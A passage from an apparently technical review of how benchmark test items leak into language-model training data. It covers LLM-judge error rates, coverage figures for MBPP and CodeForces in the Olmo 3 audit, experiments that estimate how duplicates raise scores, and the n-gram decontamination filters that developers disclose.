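- If 90 are duplicates, it misses 15 and wrongly accepts 41, so it counts 116.

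The two kinds of error cancel out when about 21% of the pairs are duplicates. Below that, the count is too high. In the data used to train the MBPP classifier, 9% of the pairs were duplicates.

The second check by Gemini 3 Pro should have removed some false positives. However, its prompt included the earlier reasoning about the pair, with a warning that the reasoning might be wrong. A judge that sees an argument for one answer may be more likely to agree with it, so a second check without that reasoning would have been stronger evidence.

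False positives affect coverage more than they affect the number of pairs, because a single wrong acceptance is enough to make a clean item look contaminated. If the judge reads n pairs for an item without duplicates and wrongly accepts each with probability f, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

| False-positive rate | 1 pair read | 100 pairs read | 500 pairs read |
|---|---|---|---|
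| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 99% |

The formula assumes independent errors. In practice they probably cluster on items with many borderline matches, which would make the effect smaller.

Missed duplicates matter less. If an item has three duplicates on its list and the judge independently has a 70% chance of recognising each, it has a 97% chance of finding at least one. Reading further down the list therefore catches nearly every item with several duplicates, but it also wrongly counts more and more clean items as leaked.

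In the Olmo 3 audit, each test item could have up to 500 matches. False positives are unlikely to explain the MBPP results, because a typical item had dozens of confirmed duplicates. They are harder to rule out for CodeForces. Its 468 problems could have up to 234,000 matches, and the audit confirmed 1,150, or about 0.5%, so a false-positive rate of 0.5% after both checks could have produced all of them. That is implausible, because many of the confirmed passages repeat the problem almost verbatim, and Gemini accepted none of the 46 related or unrelated pairs in the hand-labelled set. But 46 pairs are too few to rule out a rate as high as 6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, someone would have to label about 3,000 non-duplicates and find that Gemini accepted none of them.

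### What each kind of match proves

An exact match is strong evidence of leakage when the text is too long and arbitrary for two people to have written it independently. ZebraLogic's larger puzzles meet that standard. Each puzzle gives clues about the people in a row of houses, and the solver works out who has which colour, pet and so on. A puzzle with four houses and four attributes has (4!)⁴ = 331,776 possible solutions, and there are many ways to choose and word the clues for each.

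Spiesberger and colleagues checked the ten nearest passages in Olmo 3's training data for each of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles. At least 49.5% of the puzzles had an exact duplicate, with its solution, in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. Among puzzles of size 4 × 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. Olmo 3's developers had used ZebraLogic as an evaluation benchmark and have since fixed the problem.

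ZebraLogic puzzles certainly leaked into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, but the scores alone don't show how much they helped. The model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after training on worked examples, 28.4% after training on ranked answers and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the ranked answers, so they attribute the rise to 28.4% to better general reasoning. They think the leaked puzzles probably caused the further rise to 32.9%. This is plausible, but reinforcement learning also included other problems, which may have helped. The model also gained less in the stage with the leak (4.5 points) than in the stage before it (10.4 points).

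Near duplicates with different numbers are weaker evidence, because they reveal a method rather than an answer. In the GSM8K pair about Emil and Diane, let a be the person's age at a future date and g the number of years until then. One relative will be 2a years old and the other a/2, so the sum of their ages today is

$$2a+\frac{a}{2}-2g$$

For Emil, a = 24 and g = 5, which gives 50. For Diane, a = 30 and g = 14, which gives 47.

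Yang and colleagues worry that models trained on such pairs memorise solutions that don't carry over to other kinds of problem, but they leave open whether the pairs should count as contamination. Here the training question belongs to GSM8K itself, so the match is evidence that the benchmark contains similar questions, not that anyone leaked the test set.

A semantic match gives even less information about where a passage came from. One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its match in the training data is the maximum-subarray problem, a standard exercise that asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list.

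The two problems become the same if you replace every 0 in the string with +1 and every 1 with −1. For example, 1001000 becomes −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1. The run with the largest sum starts at the second number and adds up to 4. It corresponds to 001000, which has five 0s and one 1, a difference of 4. Both solutions go through the numbers once, keeping a running sum and starting again when it falls below zero.

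The judge labelled this pair a subset match because a function for any list of numbers also works for lists of +1 and −1. But the training passage doesn't mention strings or the substitution. A model that has learned to solve the list problem still has to recognize that the string problem can be converted into it. There is also no reason to think the passage came from MBPP, since the maximum-subarray problem appears in many programming courses.

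### Coverage and search depth

All 257 MBPP tasks had at least one confirmed duplicate in the searched data, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported 78% for CodeForces, and the revision lowered the count by about eight problems.

These figures depend heavily on how many matches the judge reads. If it had read only the nearest passage, CodeForces coverage would have been the 28.4% mentioned earlier, or 133 problems instead of about 355. One likely reason is that contest problems are presented as stories, so the nearest passage may share the story or the layout, while a passage with the same underlying problem ranks lower.

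Coverage figures from different audits are therefore comparable only if the judges check a similar number of matches per test item, k. Yang and colleagues used k = 1 for CodeAlpaca and FLAN. With k = 1, the CodeForces figure would have been little more than a third of what Spiesberger and colleagues reported. Reporting coverage at several values of k, such as 1, 10 and 100, is more informative. If coverage is still rising at the largest k, the true figure is probably higher, provided that the judge makes few false positives. Searching only a 1% sample of the pretraining data also lowers coverage.

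Coverage is the same whether an item has one duplicate or a hundred. It also doesn't distinguish between training stages, although a duplicate in a small post-training set may affect the model differently from one in a web crawl. MBPP had duplicates in all five datasets. CodeForces duplicates were most common in the main pretraining mix and in the two post-training sets of worked examples and ranked answers.

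In the revised paper, easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. A model would probably score higher on easier problems anyway, so a higher score on problems with duplicates doesn't show that the duplicates helped.

### Is a shared algorithm contamination?

Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 of the audit's confirmed pairs by type of duplicate. These were all 1,150 CodeForces pairs, plus 1,200 MBPP pairs with at most five per task.

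| Form of duplication | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly verbatim | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary task, such as keeping even numbers instead of removing odd ones | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Training task is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same algorithm, different problem | 63.2% | 42.9% |

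These forms are not sharply separated. The model labeled 2.2% of the MBPP pairs, or about 26, as nearly verbatim, but the error tables show only one exact MBPP duplicate in the corpus. The largest group is still clear, since in nearly two thirds of the CodeForces pairs the two problems have different statements and share only the algorithm that solves them.

Spiesberger and colleagues count these pairs because a model that has learned to solve one problem "effectively has the other". This argument is strongest for programming contests, where the story mostly hides which algorithm is needed, and finding that algorithm is often most of the work. If the model has already trained on a problem that differs only in its story, a correct answer is weak evidence that it could have found the algorithm on its own.

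However, learning usually means being able to apply a known method to a new problem. Human contestants prepare by solving old problems, and nobody considers that cheating. Recognising the maximum-subarray problem in a question about binary strings is arguably the skill that the question tests. If prior exposure to the method counted as contamination, any good algorithms textbook would contaminate most programming benchmarks.

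Knowledge questions raise the same issue. An MMLU question asks which meat is in a traditional Reuben sandwich, and Yang and colleagues found a FLAN example that gives a short text containing the answer (corned beef) and then asks the same question. It is reasonable to count the repeated question as contamination. But if FLAN had contained only the text, few people would call it contamination, because the benchmark is meant to test whether the model has learned such facts.

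Some developers use a narrower definition of contamination. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model from the carmaker Xpeng. The team compared the model's instruction data with benchmark questions, passed pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to an LLM judge, and then had people inspect them. They counted a pair only if the training example matched the benchmark question in both meaning and what it tested, and excluded examples that were "semantically related but independently constructed". This avoids treating ordinary learning as contamination, but it is hard to apply because reviewers can rarely tell from two texts alone whether one was written independently of the other. Developers also have an interest in deciding that it was, since this lowers their contamination count.

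The CodeForces figure also depends on a looser definition of a match. For MBPP, the judge had to decide whether two texts describe the same programming task. For CodeForces, it had to decide, in the prompt's words, whether "exposure to the corpus problem during training could help solve the test problem", and the final check was whether the training problem gives significant insight into a major part of the test problem. Helping with a problem is a much weaker requirement than being enough to solve it, so some of the pairs may not be semantic duplicates in the strict sense. The coverage figures for the two benchmarks therefore measure somewhat different things.

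A rough calculation shows how much the definition matters. The 1,150 CodeForces pairs belong to about 355 problems, or 3.2 pairs per problem. Suppose that 63.2% of the pairs, spread at random, share only an algorithm. If every covered problem had the average number of pairs, the share left with none after removing them would be

$$0.632^{3.2}\approx 0.23$$

Coverage would then fall from 75.9% to about 59%. It would probably fall further in practice, because many problems presumably have only one or two pairs, and pairs for the same problem are likely to have the same form.

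The right definition depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know how well a model handles common programming tasks can ignore pairs that share an algorithm, because future tasks will have similar counterparts in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this view as valid, as long as people who hold it say so. The same pairs are a serious concern for someone who takes a CodeForces score as evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems, although they are not evidence of leakage in either case.

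### Are there four duplicates per 10,000 texts?

Spiesberger and colleagues' estimate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 training texts would mean 140,000 for each MBPP item, far more than the tens to a hundred they report finding. The February version of the paper put the frequency at no more than one in a million, which is 400 times lower. The judge read too few matches to find anywhere near 140,000, but a number that large is still hard to believe. With 257 MBPP tasks, duplicates would make up

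$$257\times\frac{4}{10{,}000}\approx 10\%$$

of all the texts, unless many of them matched several tasks at once. It isn't plausible that a tenth of a corpus made up largely of web pages consists of beginners' Python exercises.

The likely explanation is that the estimate gives too much weight to the small post-training sets. It is based on random samples of 100 texts from the 0.1% closest to each item. On average, 40% of the sampled texts were duplicates. The post-training sets contain about 2.4 million texts, so their closest 0.1% is only 2,400 texts per item, compared with nearly 348,000 for the pretraining sample. If two thirds of the 2,400 were duplicates and none of the 348,000 were, averaging equally over three post-training and two pretraining datasets would give 40%, exactly as reported. Yet each item would have only 1,600 duplicates, or about one in 220,000 texts. The audit did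 find MBPP duplicates in the pretraining data, so the real number is probably higher than in this example, but the 40% alone isn't enough to determine how much higher.

A better estimate would treat each dataset separately and multiply its share of duplicates by the number of texts it contributes. Even then, a sample of 100 texts is too small for the pretraining data. If none of them were duplicates, the true share could still be 3%, which would mean about 10,000 duplicates per item. Sampling more heavily from the highest similarity bands, where most of the duplicates are, would give a more precise estimate.

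For post-training data alone, 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts may be about right. In the example, 1,600 duplicates among 2.4 million texts is nearly 7 per 10,000. Spiesberger and colleagues used their estimate to decide how many duplicates to add in a fine-tuning experiment. Because that experiment simulates post-training, the error matters less than it would for a claim about the whole corpus.

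## Testing whether the matches raised the score

A duplicate of a test item in the training data shows only that a model could have learned from it. *LeakScale* (2026) points out that a model can train on a test item without any change in its behaviour, and that a compact benchmark-specific association can change its answers without leaving an obvious match in the text. The effect of contamination is the difference between the model's score and the score it would have got without the duplicates.

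Nobody can observe that second score directly, so an auditor has to estimate it, either from the existing model's results, which takes little compute, or by training another model.

### Comparing items with and without matches

Singh and colleagues call the usual measure the estimated performance gain. It is the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark minus its accuracy on the items that the check did not flag. If the check flags a share q of the items, and the model's accuracy is A_f on the flagged items and A_c on the clean ones, then

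$$\text{gain}=\big[qA_f+(1-q)A_c\big]-A_c=q\,(A_f-A_c)$$

Suppose a check flags 300 of 1,000 items, and the model correctly answers 80% of the flagged items and 60% of the clean ones. Its overall score is 66%, which is 6 points above its score on the clean items, so the estimated gain is 6 points. If the check had flagged only two items, with the same 20-point gap, the estimated gain would have been 0.04 points.

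Meta used this measure for Llama 3, but found matches with n-grams instead of embeddings. It flagged an item if a large enough share of its tokens were in 8-grams that also occurred in the pretraining data. For each benchmark, Meta chose the threshold that produced the largest significant gain across three model sizes.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | Gain, 8B model | Gain, 70B model | Gain, 405B model |
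|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| MATH | 1% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

PIQA and Natural Questions had nearly the same share of flagged items but very different gains, so the share alone is a poor guide to the size of the gain. For MMLU, HumanEval and MBPP, the check flagged so many items that Meta could not usefully estimate the gain.

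It is hard to believe that contamination caused the 41-point gain on BIG-Bench Hard. The 405B model scored 85.9% overall, so a gain that large means it got about 45% of the clean items right and 88% of the flagged ones. BIG-Bench Hard combines 23 different tasks, and the clean 5% may come mostly from one or two unusually difficult ones.

Choosing the threshold with the largest gain also pushes the estimate up, because it favours thresholds that happened to leave a weak set of clean items. Singh and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the gain by its standard error:

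$$z=\frac{\text{gain}}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. In the example with 700 clean items, z is about 3.4. If two thresholds give the same gain, the one that leaves more clean items has the higher z. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the highest of many z-scores can still be a fluke.

They also found no measurable gain from the matches on COPA or SIQA for any of the seven models they tested, even though n-gram checks flagged up to about half of the items.

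An auditor who uses embeddings can calculate the same gain by counting an item as contaminated if the judge confirmed a duplicate, or if its s_max is above a threshold. The Olmo 3 audit shows two limits of this method. Every MBPP item had a duplicate, so there were no clean items to compare with. For CodeForces, about 355 problems had duplicates and 113 did not. With accuracy near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between groups of those sizes is nearly 11 points, so a real difference of 8 points could easily go undetected.

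### Difficulty as a confounder

In the Olmo 3 audit, the CodeForces problems with duplicates tended to be easier, so a gap in accuracy between problems with and without duplicates may reflect only difficulty. Here is an invented example in which duplicates have no effect.

| Problems | Number with duplicates | Accuracy | Number without | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 80% | 10 | 80% |
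| Hard | 50 | 30% | 50 | 30% |
| All | 140 | 62% | 60 | 38% |

The model does equally well on problems with and without duplicates at each level of difficulty. Yet the overall gap is 24 points, and the estimated performance gain is nearly 17, because most of the problems without duplicates are hard.

An auditor can remove this error by comparing problems of similar difficulty, such as those within a narrow band of CodeForces ratings. These ratings are based on how contestants did, so they measure difficulty for people, which may not match difficulty for a model. The auditor can also give the same items to a model of similar ability that did not train on the duplicates. If that model has the same score gap, the duplicates probably didn't cause it.

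Comparisons between models have their own confounders. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tested a comparison that treats a model as exposed to a benchmark if it came out late enough to have trained on it. The study estimated each model's ability from its results on all the other benchmarks, then checked whether exposed models did better on each item than their ability predicted. It averaged these item effects twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on the precise estimates. If the two averages have opposite signs, the comparison is confounded and can't be used to measure contamination. The study used this check to justify switching to comparisons within the same item.

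### Does similarity predict accuracy?

Yauney and colleagues tested whether language models do better on items with closer neighbours, as one might expect if duplicates raise scores, and found no such relation. For each task in BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of tests, they averaged the items' maximum similarity to the pretraining corpus and compared that average with the model's score on the task. For Pythia-6.9B, the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.08 (p = 0.78). For T5 v1.1 XL, it was −0.10 without examples in the prompt and −0.26 with two.

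These correlations are imprecise. The reported p-values imply only about 16 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.08 correlation runs from roughly −0.43 to 0.55. The tasks also differ in difficulty for many reasons unrelated to the training data. But even within tasks, Yauney and colleagues found that the items Pythia got right did not have significantly closer neighbours than the items it got wrong. They found the same for a T5 model fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, whether they measured similarity to the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data.

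The researchers did find a relation between similarity and accuracy when they kept the task the same and changed the language. Pythia had to decide whether a post came from a web forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. It did best in English, the main language of its training data, and its accuracy fell as the researchers translated more of each post. They measured similarity here by comparing token frequencies, not embeddings.

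Another version of the task used the same kind of posts but asked whether the author had posted before or after noon. Similarity to the training data was nearly the same as in the earlier version, but the model's accuracy was no better than chance. A training corpus can therefore contain a lot of text similar to the test items without helping the model answer them.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy was strongly related to the similarity between a test image and its nearest training image. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and it can classify an image by choosing the label that fits best. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, it classified 35% of images correctly when the nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the similarity was close to 1.

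This relation may have a confounder too. The similarity scores came from another CLIP model, and a drawing that CLIP models represent poorly might both have distant neighbours and be likely to be misclassified. To find out whether the close images raised accuracy, the researchers had to remove them from the training data and retrain.

### Removing the closest images

The researchers trained a model on about 200 million web images combined with the ImageNet training set. Then, for each of six test sets, they removed every image that was closer to a test image than any ImageNet training image was, and trained another model from scratch on the remaining data.

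| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet validation | 0.4 million | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.3 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |

The 5.4-point drop on sketches is probably real. Accuracy on ObjectNet ranged only from 43.7% to 45.3% across all the retrained models, which suggests that runs differ by chance by about a point or two. But the drop is small compared with CLIP's advantage over models trained on ImageNet alone. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would expect CLIP to score about 14% on sketches, based on the usual relation between photo and sketch accuracy in those models. CLIP exceeded this by 36 points before the closest images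 were removed and by nearly 31 points afterward, so those images account for only about 15% of the advantage.

The removal left many useful images in the training data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the researchers removed very similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats. Removing more images had a larger effect. When they deleted 50 to 150 million images, starting with those most similar to the test set, accuracy fell much faster than when they deleted the same number at random. Starting with the least similar images did little harm, even after they had deleted half the data.

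### Why the studies differ

One likely reason for the difference between CLIP and the language models is that CLIP's neighbours more often contain the answer. A web image that closely resembles a test sketch of a dog probably has a caption that mentions a dog, which is the answer. A web page close to a BIG-bench question may discuss the same topic without answering it.

The range of similarities also differed. Some sketches had no close match, while 3.1% had near duplicates in the full web collection. Yauney and colleagues suggest that their tasks may all have been so similar to the training data that the remaining differences didn't matter. Embedding whole documents could also have made them miss a test question inside a long page. They mention another possible reason for their result, which is that a model that does badly on nearly everything can't show much benefit from similarity.

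The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence that leaks are harmless. If 2% of a task's items had verbatim copies that raised their maximum similarity from 0.6 to 1, the task's average would rise by only 0.008. Even if the model answered all of those items from memory, comparing task averages would be unlikely to reveal it.

### Training on reworded test items

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates directly by adding them to the training data. Besides the GSM8K experiment described earlier, they trained Llama 2 on reworded and translated versions of MMLU, and Code Llama on rewritten HumanEval solutions.

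| Model and benchmark | Before | After training on rewordings | After training on translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.3 | 82.0 | 74.3 (Chinese) |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| Code Llama 7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 67.7 | 45.7 (C) |
| Code Llama 13B, HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (C) |

These MMLU figures are for rewordings of both the question and the answer options. When the options kept their original wording, the 13B model reached 89.9. Translation into another human language preserved most of the benefit, but C solutions helped much less than Python ones when the test asked for Python.

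Yang and colleagues trained the MMLU models on the reworded test set 16 times over. The original models were given five example questions in their prompts, while the retrained models were given none. This probably favoured the original models, so the effect of training may be slightly larger than the difference in the table. The main limitation is that the training data included a version of every test item, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models had memorised the answers or become better at this kind of question.

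### Seen, unseen and control items

Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half to separate these possibilities. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on duplicates of one half (the seen items), then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark as a control.

The three scores help distinguish different kinds of learning. If only the seen items improve, the model has probably memorised them. If both halves improve but the control does not, the model has learned something specific to the benchmark, which Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation. If the control improves as well, at least part of what the model learned is more general.

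Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step answers for the duplicates. In the table, "close non-duplicates" are the non-duplicate training texts with the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark. The rows with no training give the accuracy on the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen | Unseen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
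| MuSR | Semantic duplicates (same plot, new story) | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | Close non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates (reworded) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates (reworded, reordered, new categories) | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Close non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
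| MBPP | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Close non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Accuracy on MuSR's murder mysteries rose by about 20 points on both halves, and training on exact duplicates helped no more than training on new stories with the same plot. The model wasn't just remembering who the murderer was, because it did equally well on mysteries it had never trained on.

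One possible explanation is that Olmo 3 copied Claude's way of solving these mysteries. Claude Opus 4.5 gets 91.6% of them right. In a related experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues had the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, which gets 84.0% right, write the answers instead. Olmo 3 then scored 81% to 83%, compared with 86% to 87% with Claude as the teacher. In both cases it scored slightly below its teacher.

If so, training on new mysteries unrelated to any test item might have worked just as well. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, made this kind of comparison with GPT-2 Large, a much older and smaller model. They continued its pretraining either on the test items or on an equally large set of other items from the same dataset, then fine-tuned both versions on the normal training set. On three summarisation datasets, the two versions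 mostly did about equally well, and both usually beat a model without the extra pretraining. Much of the apparent effect of contamination therefore came from training on similar material.

It is less clear whether the MuSR gain is shallow. The control was True Detective, a set of detective puzzles. Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on it, and guessing would give about 24%, so the puzzles may be too hard for the model to show any improvement.

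On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, but semantic duplicates barely helped. Puzzles altered in three ways at once lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that these puzzles and their worked answers were too different from the originals.

Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic puzzles, so many of the "unseen" items were not new to it. ARC-Challenge is also a poor control because it consists of science questions, and a model could get better at logic puzzles without getting better at those.

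On MBPP, exact duplicates mostly helped with the seen items, as one would expect from memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves, by 8.7 and 7.2 points. They raised the HumanEval control even more, from 55.3 to 67.0, so the gain was not limited to MBPP. Of the three controls, only HumanEval both resembles its benchmark and is well within the model's abilities. The semantic duplicates included several different solutions to each task, with a comment above each line of code, so training on them may have improved the model's Python in general. However, the 11.7-point gain on HumanEval is uncertain, with a margin of error of about 10.5 points if the two runs are treated as independent.

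Training on close neighbours that were not duplicates produced no clear gain on any benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that duplication, rather than similarity of topic, causes the improvement. The MBPP result supports this, although its margin of error is wide enough to include a moderate gain. The MuSR result is weaker evidence, because even the closest texts in the corpus did not resemble murder mysteries. Training on them tests the effect of unrelated text more than that of similar text.

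Training on the close neighbours reduced ZebraLogic accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%, so an auditor can't assume that training on text similar to a benchmark raises the score. Most of these neighbours were much easier puzzles, which may have taught the model to stop reasoning too early.

### A more realistic dose

In these experiments, the model trained on almost nothing but duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran another test with a smaller share. They fine-tuned each of three base models on three versions of a dataset of 10,000 post-training examples. The first version contained only ordinary examples. In the second, 500 of the examples were semantic duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of the 125 seen items. The third had four exact copies of each seen item instead. The table shows accuracy on the unseen half after ten passes through the data.

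| Model | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates | Gain from semantic duplicates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 | 11.4 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 9.9 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 11.4 | 0.009 |

On the seen items, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 16.9, 13.2 and 15.3 points. The part of the gain that is specific to the duplicated items is the difference between the gains on the two halves:

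$$(S_{\text{dup}}-S_{\text{clean}})-(U_{\text{dup}}-U_{\text{clean}})$$

Here S and U are the accuracies on seen and unseen items. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy improved by 13.2 − 9.9 = 3.3 points more on seen items than on unseen ones. The difference was 5.5 points for Olmo 3 and 3.9 for Qwen3.5-9B. So the improvement on items without duplicates was between two thirds and three quarters as large as the improvement on seen items.

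In the Qwen3 experiment, the comparison between clean and contaminated test items described earlier would have attributed only a few points to contamination, because the supposedly clean items had also benefited. The comparison can therefore underestimate the performance gain as well as overestimate it.

The evidence for Olmo 3 is the weakest of the three models. After five passes, the clean model scored 57.4% on unseen items and the contaminated one 56.5%. By the tenth pass the clean model had fallen to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of the final gap. The contaminated model's final score is only 5 points above the clean model's score after five passes. The p-value of 0.037 is also above the threshold of about 0.008 that a correction for testing three models at two points in training would require. The Qwen results are more convincing because the contaminated Qwen3.5-9B was already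 12.6 points ahead of the clean one after five passes (p < 0.001), and both clean Qwen models improved during training.

The amount of duplicate training is also questionable, because it was based on the doubtful estimate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts. That estimate came from MBPP, whose exercises are very common, while Olmo 3's data contains no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because every seen item had four duplicates, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. The models also made ten passes through the data, so they trained on versions of each seen item 40 times. Developers usually make only a few passes through their post-training data.

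The clean data contained no murder mysteries, so the experiment can't separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of practice on the same type of problem. A fourth version, with 500 newly generated mysteries, would have separated them. If it produced the same gain on unseen items, any sufficiently similar practice material would raise a benchmark score, whether or not it duplicated a test item. The evidence that such a gain is shallow is also limited, because True Detective scores stayed flat, near chance, for Olmo 3 but rose modestly for the contaminated Qwen3 model.

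### Inserting test items at random during pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments may not be a good guide to how a few copies of a test item in a pretraining corpus affect a model's score. To measure that effect, researchers insert test items into the corpus and train a model on it. If they choose the items at random, the inserted items are no easier on average than the rest, so difficulty doesn't confound the comparison.

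*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) describes one way to test this. The researchers placed benchmark questions at random positions in the pretraining data, with a marker before and after each one to separate it from other documents. OLMo-1B, one of the models in the study, processes about 4 million tokens before each weight update, so a 100-token question makes up about one part in 42,000 of the tokens in a single update.

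In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and randomly assigned test items to appear up to 256 times. Items assigned zero copies served as controls. They had also searched for existing copies of the inserted material so that the copy counts would be accurate. All the inserted text, including book passages and biographies for other experiments, made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

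On some benchmarks, the models began to memorise items after a single copy. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, and the larger models memorised items after fewer copies. The effect on a score therefore depends on the sizes of the model and the corpus as well as the number of copies.

Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of timing by inserting the items during only one part of training in a separate set of 1-billion-parameter models. The finished model did not retain the items when all the copies appeared in the first quarter, but when they appeared in the last quarter, it retained more than a model that had received them throughout. A leak in post-training data is thus probably more harmful than an equally large leak early in pretraining, since the model has less training left in which to forget it.

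Memorising some items did not reliably help the models with unseen ones. WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun or a blank in a sentence refers to, comes in pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. For example, a trophy may not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large (the trophy) or too small (the suitcase). Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence from each pair. The models then did worse on the other sentence than on items from pairs they had never seen, presumably because they repeated the memorised answer. Accuracy also sometimes fell as the number of inserted copies rose when the test presented an item in a different format from the copies.

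These results seem to conflict with the MuSR experiments, in which unseen items improved as much as seen ones or nearly as much. Differences in the training data may explain this. Wei and colleagues scattered bare questions and answers through a huge corpus, while Spiesberger and colleagues used worked solutions that made up at least 5% of a small training set. Because worked solutions demonstrate a method, they can help with other questions, which bare answers mostly can't.

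Insertion experiments need held-out items to tell these effects apart. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a small design that an auditor could copy. Pythia-160M is trained for 400 more steps on ordinary text mixed with 200 items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, while another 200 items are held out. Pythia's earlier training data may have included SQuAD, so the experiment can measure only the effect of the additional exposure.

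According to the same study, measuring what would happen if more of the benchmark leaked requires training a separate model for each amount of contamination, because a larger leak might also change how the model does on the items that didn't leak. An auditor can also plot one trained model's scores on test sets in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the items are ones it trained on, but this only shows how well a detection method works at each level.

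## Removing close matches from training data

A developer who finds test items in the training data can delete them before training the next model. The search works as it does in an audit, but errors have different effects. A false match, which would make an audit's count wrong, leads the filter to delete one harmless training example, usually a small loss. A missed duplicate stays in the data and may raise the next model's benchmark score.

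### What developers disclose

Nearly all the methods described by large developers compare words. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model reports, the newest of which is the November 2025 report for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Disclosed method |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, Qwen, Qwen 2.5-Math | 13-grams |
| GPT-4 | Substrings |
| Llama 3 | Exact matches |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10-grams |
| Olmo 3 | 13-grams, then further steps for texts with a match |
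| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact matches, substrings and 20-grams |
| Gemini 2.5 | n-grams, and a semantic method that the report does not name |

According to the survey, newer releases either don't mention decontamination or refer to older reports. Olmo 3's later steps run only on texts that already share a 13-gram with a test item, so they don't check thoroughly reworded test items.

The survey lists Llama 3 under exact matches only, although Meta's contamination analysis used 8-grams. It also groups developers who deleted matches with those who only measured them, so it is better evidence of how developers look for matches than of what they remove.

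### Testing the published filters

Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several of these methods and ran them on the duplicates they had confirmed in Olmo 3's training data. Each CodeForces percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 1,150 confirmed pairs.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50-character substrings) | 75 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13-grams) | 70 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
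| Olmo 3 (full pipeline) | 67 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
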